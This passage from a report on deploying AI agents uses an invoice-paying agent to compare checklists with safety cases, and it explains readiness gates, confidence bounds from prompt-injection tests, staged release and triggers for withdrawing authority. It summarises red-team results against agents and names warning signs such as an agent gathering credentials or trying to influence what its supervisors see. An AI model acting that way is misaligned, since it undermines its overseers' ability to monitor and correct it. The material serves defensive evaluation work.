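The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Testers signed in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards forbidden subjects. For example, a tester with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. They then checked for leaks by comparing the answers with those that authorised users received. This gives a company much better evidence than confirming that access controls are switched on, although it covers only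 the questions the testers thought to ask.

Surgery provides evidence on whether checklists change results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues found much less benefit in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

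Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without checklists, so other changes could have affected both results. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Or staff in the first study may have used the checklist more carefully. If so, making companies complete a checklist for every agent may achieve little unless staff also change how they work.

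No published study appears to link agent checklists to fewer incidents. The Forum expects its profile to speed up deployment and lower risk, but reports no results from companies that have used it. Singapore's case studies include some savings figures. Dayos, for instance, cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, but that doesn't show whether its risk tiers prevented any harm.

A study could test whether checklists reduce incidents by introducing one to different teams at different times and counting incidents the same way throughout. Comparing companies that use checklists with those that don't wouldn't be enough, because careful companies may be more likely to use checklists and may have fewer incidents anyway.

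### Arguing that an agent is safe enough

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used them. For the invoice agent, part of one might look like this:

- **Claim:** The agent can't send more than £20,000 to the wrong accounts before a person checks its payments.
- **Argument:** Every payment goes through the accounting system, which enforces a £20,000 daily cap. The next day's allowance opens only after a clerk has checked the payments.
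- **Evidence:** Testers tried to exceed the cap 50 times, using both function calls and the payment form, and the system refused every time.
- **Assumptions:** The agent can't change the cap or open the company's online bank, and the clerk will spot a wrong payment.

A reviewer can challenge assumptions that are written down. For example, the evidence doesn't show that the agent has no access to the online bank, so the company would have to test that too. A tick beside "payment cap" wouldn't reveal that gap. The Forum's profile collects much of the evidence a safety case needs, but its completion tests check each section separately and don't require a single argument that connects them.

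*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that it could cause one but would behave well. The paper addresses much graver dangers than a misdirected payment, but the distinction is useful here. The company can argue that its agent is unable to change bank details because the agent's account lacks permission. That is stronger than arguing that the agent will ignore a fraudster's instructions, since a better attacker might find instructions that work.

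Safety cases take more skill and time than checklists, and they can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

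The invoice company could use a short checklist for agents that only read or draft, and write a safety case for the one that sends money. Someone who didn't build the agent should review the safety case and look for a payment it doesn't cover.

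## How much evidence is enough to deploy or widen authority?

The invoice company has built both versions of its agent in a test copy of the accounting system. It now has to decide which of them, if either, may pay real suppliers. It assesses both against the same ten items, which it has chosen from the published checklists. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.)

| Item | Evidence from the function-calling version | Evidence from the computer-using version |
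|---|---|---|
| 1. Owner | The finance director has signed for the risk | The same |
| 2. Scope | A signed list of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | The same |
| 3. Access | The system refuses every request except reading invoices, looking up suppliers and paying | A tester signed in as the agent can't open the bank details page or another website |
| 4. Payment check | The harness blocks calls with a wrong amount or account | The checking program recognises a payment made by a click or the Enter key, and blocks wrong ones |
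| 5. Loss limit | The accounting system refuses payments above either cap | The same, through the payment form |
| 6. Accuracy | The agent handles 300 past invoices correctly | The same, with some buttons moved and notices covering the page |
| 7. Hostile content | 100 different attacks cause no wrong payment | The same, including attacks visible only on the screen |
| 8. Record | An auditor can trace ten payments and identify the software versions | The same, using screenshots where necessary |
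| 9. Stopping | No payment leaves after staff stop the agent | The same, and the browser session ends |
| 10. Review | A date for the next review and a list of changes that would bring it forward | The same, plus an alert when the screen changes |

The computer-using version passes nine items but fails item 9, because after staff stopped it, its browser stayed signed in and payments it had scheduled still went out. The function-calling version passes eight items, but its log omits the harness version and nobody has set a date for the next review.

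### Why a total score misleads

The computer-using version scores nine in total and the other version scores eight. But an engineer and a manager could fix the other version's two faults in an afternoon, and neither fault lets a wrong payment through. The computer-using version's fault is more serious because staff can't stop a mistake after they notice it, and good record-keeping and a named owner don't make up for that.

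Giving stopping more weight helps only if the weight is very large. Suppose the weights add up to W and the pass mark is T. A version that fails only item i scores W − wᵢ, so that failure blocks release only if

wᵢ > W − T

With a pass mark of 80%, failing one item guarantees an overall fail only if that item has more than a fifth of the total weight. At most four items can have that much, but the invoice company has at least five that it can't do without: access, the payment check, the loss limit, resistance to hostile content, and stopping.

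The company should therefore make these items readiness gates, so failing any one of them blocks release. An item should be a gate if failing it would allow serious harm that the other controls don't limit. The ability to stop the agent is already a release condition in the World Economic Forum's profile.

For the remaining items, the company can accept a shortfall if someone agrees to fix it by a set date. A total score is still useful for choosing between two versions that have passed every gate. Here, the function-calling version can enter a limited trial, but the computer-using version has to wait until staff can stop it.

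### What a clean test proves

A gate such as "100 attacks cause no wrong payment" needs some statistics to interpret. Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is called the 95% upper bound. A clean result doesn't rule out failure rates below it.

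| Clean result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 72 tests | 4.2% |
| 0 in 110 | 2.7% |
| 0 in 300 | 1.0% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row matches Anthropic's September browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with all safeguards on. That result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

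The ten attempts Anthropic made in each scenario share a website, an attack and a harmful goal, so their outcomes are likely to be similar. Counting them as 1,100 independent tests, for a bound of 0.27%, would therefore overstate the evidence. Without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts came from only 10 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success.

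A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if the 29 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 10 scenarios, ρ would be about 0.2. The 1,100 attempts would then count as about 400 independent ones, giving a bound of roughly 0.75%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no successes, so counting scenarios is safer.

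The same caution applies to a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Anthropic reports that in July, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Counting the 72 scenarios rather than the attempts gives a cautious upper bound of 4.2% on the success rate for each model.

### Are the tests like the real work?

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the test. If the company picks 300 past invoices at random, the result is a good guide to similar future invoices. Testers choose attack scenarios instead of sampling them at random, so those results are a weaker guide to future attacks.

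The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark come from public competitions. In one of these, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). A random attack would probably succeed less often than the ones Gray Swan selected, and most invoices contain no attack. But a fraudster may invent an attack that no competitor tried.

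Changing the test can greatly change the result. In June, Anthropic reported that 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against an unprotected Claude Mythos 5. In September, the figure for Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, was 6.04%. Anthropic had replaced the scenarios and attacks and had begun counting answers from fallback models. No single failure rate covers all attacks, so neither figure is the model's true rate.

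A company can also spoil its own tests by reusing them. If the agent fails three of the 100 attacks and engineers fix those three, a second run on the same 100 shows little about how the agent would handle new ones. Apollo Research, a safety company, avoided this problem when it tested auto mode. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

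The company should also choose its measure before it sees the results. In one of Anthropic's June coding tests, safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic found that the rise could easily be due to chance, but a team that chose its measure afterwards could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

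### How risk grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts against Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 8.6%, but Anthropic reports 6.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a rate of 0.55%, the lowest that rounds to 0.6%, would give 7.9%.

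The likely explanation is that some cases are much easier to attack than others, while the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the successes are concentrated in a few vulnerable cases, repeated attempts mostly succeed on cases where an earlier attempt already had, and rarely succeed on the others. The third column below assumes, for illustration, that 12% of cases are vulnerable and that each attempt on a vulnerable case has a 5% chance of success.

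| Attempts | Same chance everywhere | 12% of cases vulnerable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

Other mixtures of weak and strong cases would also fit, so this doesn't prove that 12% of cases are vulnerable. But an attacker would have a 70% chance of success after 200 attempts under the first assumption, and never more than a 12% chance under the second.

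The formula is therefore a cautious estimate for a fixed set of attacks. It isn't an upper bound for an attacker who learns from each failure, because p then rises over time.

### A release in four stages

The World Economic Forum notes that test environments can't fully reproduce production, and IMDA recommends a gradual rollout because organisations can't anticipate every risk. The invoice company could turn the narrow start described earlier into four stages.

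| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Prepare payments, which a clerk enters by hand | 300 correct proposals in a row | 1.0% |
| 2. Act with approval | Send a payment after a clerk approves it | 600 more correct requests, and the clerk catches 30 of 30 planted errors | 0.5% |
| 3. Act alone, narrowly | Pay up to £500 to suppliers the company has paid before, and £5,000 a day | 750 correct payments and a successful stop drill | 0.4% |
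| 4. Act alone within full limits | Pay up to £2,000, and £20,000 a day | None, but a review every month | |

At 20 invoices a day, stage 1 takes three weeks and stage 2 takes six weeks. Stage 3 takes three months if 250 invoices a month qualify for it. The agent has no way to make payments in stage 1, and it must pass every gate before moving to stage 2.

The company should count what the agent requested, not what finally went out, because a clerk who corrects a wrong account number would otherwise hide the agent's error. The planted errors test how well the clerk catches mistakes. Even if the clerk catches all 30, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%, so the clerk's approval is useful but shouldn't be the only safeguard.

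An error sends the count back to zero, but a company that keeps restarting may eventually get a clean run by luck. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, and about an 18% chance of at least one in four tries. The company should decide in advance how many restarts to allow before it redesigns the agent.

The 750 payments in stage 3 are also weak evidence about larger ones. A clerk still approves those, and the company can check the agent's requests for them separately. If about 110 a month fall between £500 and £2,000, three clean months give 330 requests and a bound of 0.9%. If the finance director wants a bound of 0.4% for those too, stage 3 has to last about seven months.

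These counts measure ordinary mistakes, because few real invoices contain attacks. The company should therefore repeat the hostile-content test with new attacks before each step.

### Staged releases in practice

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's staged release of auto mode, from a research preview on the Team plan in March to general availability in July. When it became the default on individual and Team plans in August, enterprise customers and those using cloud platforms still had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change.

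Before changing the default, Anthropic ran its own attacks, commissioned the tests by Apollo and Trajectory Labs, and compared auto mode with human approval. Its announcement includes the results but no pass marks set in advance, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, also introduced coding agents in phases. According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the first phase was limited to GovTech's own staff and low-risk systems, with no external MCP tools. An organization can start small by limiting who uses an agent and what it can connect to, as well as what it may do on its own.

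### Changes that reopen the decision

If the company changes the agent, some of its test evidence no longer counts.

| What changes | Example | What the company should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier moves the company to a newer model | Accuracy and hostile-content tests, then stage 2 |
| Tools | The supplier lookup gains an option to edit records | Access tests, including combinations of tools |
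| Data | The agent starts reading suppliers' documents | Hostile-content tests and a check for leaks |
| Surface | The function-calling agent gets a browser as a fallback | The whole assessment |
| Harness | An update changes how the agent retries a failed payment | Payment check, duplicate check and stop drill |

A newer model isn't always safer. In the June browser tests, the attack success rate without safeguards was 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. With the safeguards then in use, the rates were 6.5% and 2.0%. Anthropic then developed new safeguards, and no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in the 129 scenarios. A company that had upgraded without retesting would have relied on test results from a model that was harder to attack.

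IMDA recommends managing even small changes formally because they can have outsized effects as systems grow more complex. A new sentence in the agent's prompt might need a day of accuracy tests, while a new surface needs weeks.

### Events that should reduce authority

The company should also decide in advance what would make it take authority back:

- If a wrong payment leaves the company, the agent returns to stage 2 until someone finds the cause.
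- If the agent tries to change bank details, staff investigate that day, even though the system blocked the attempt.
- If a stop drill fails or the log stops arriving, the agent loses the power to pay.
- If nobody checks yesterday's payments, today's allowance stays closed.
- If the agent accumulates unusual data or credentials, or tries to influence what its supervisors see, staff stop it immediately. The World Economic Forum lists both as early warning signs that call for containment.

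One wrong payment doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. Suppose the finance director accepts an average of one a month. By chance alone, three or more would occur in about one month in 12, and four or more in about one in 50. Four in a month would therefore be strong evidence of a change. The company should still investigate the first, because a repeatable cause, such as a misread date, could affect every later invoice.

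Any member of the accounts team should be able to reduce the agent's authority, but only the finance director should be able to restore it. Claude Code already reduces authority automatically by returning the session to manual approval after repeated blocks in auto mode. OpenAI advises companies to write down what is required to resume work after an incident, and to practise their response before granting broad autonomy. Its suggested drills include responding to a compromised tool and to an attempt to send out sensitive data.

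### The cost of waiting

Every extra month of testing has a price. If a clerk takes five minutes to pay an invoice and costs £20 an hour, paying 400 by hand costs about £670 a month. Suppose that releasing the agent a month early adds a probability q of a serious failure costing L. Waiting is worth the money if

q × L > £670

With a £20,000 daily cap and a check before each new allowance, L is about £20,000, so waiting is worthwhile only if it avoids more than a 3.4% chance of that loss. Without the daily cap, the possible loss is £240,000 by the earlier calculation, and avoiding a 0.3% chance of it would justify the delay. Test results that are enough evidence for an agent with tight limits can therefore be far too little for one without them.

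Clerks make mistakes too. If they get one payment in 200 wrong, the company already sends two wrong payments a month. After 900 clean requests in the first two stages, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 0.33%, or about 1.3 wrong payments a month. Keeping the work manual would then probably mean more errors, though an agent can repeat one mistake across a whole batch before anyone sees it. The company can measure its clerks' error rate during stage 1 to check this comparison.

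Delaying deployment can also reduce safety, as Claude Code's auto mode shows. Many users were already running Claude Code with its permission checks off, so waiting for a better classifier would have left them with no check. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks. Anthropic also reports that adopters on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because more productive teams adopted it sooner.

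None of this justifies waiving a gate. Delay is worthwhile when it could change the decision. An engineer needs two days to make the computer-using agent stop properly, and that work clearly could change it. Waiting for 3,000 clean payments to bring the error bound down to 0.1% would take seven and a half months and cost about £5,000 in clerks' time, whereas halving the daily cap would halve the possible loss the same afternoon.
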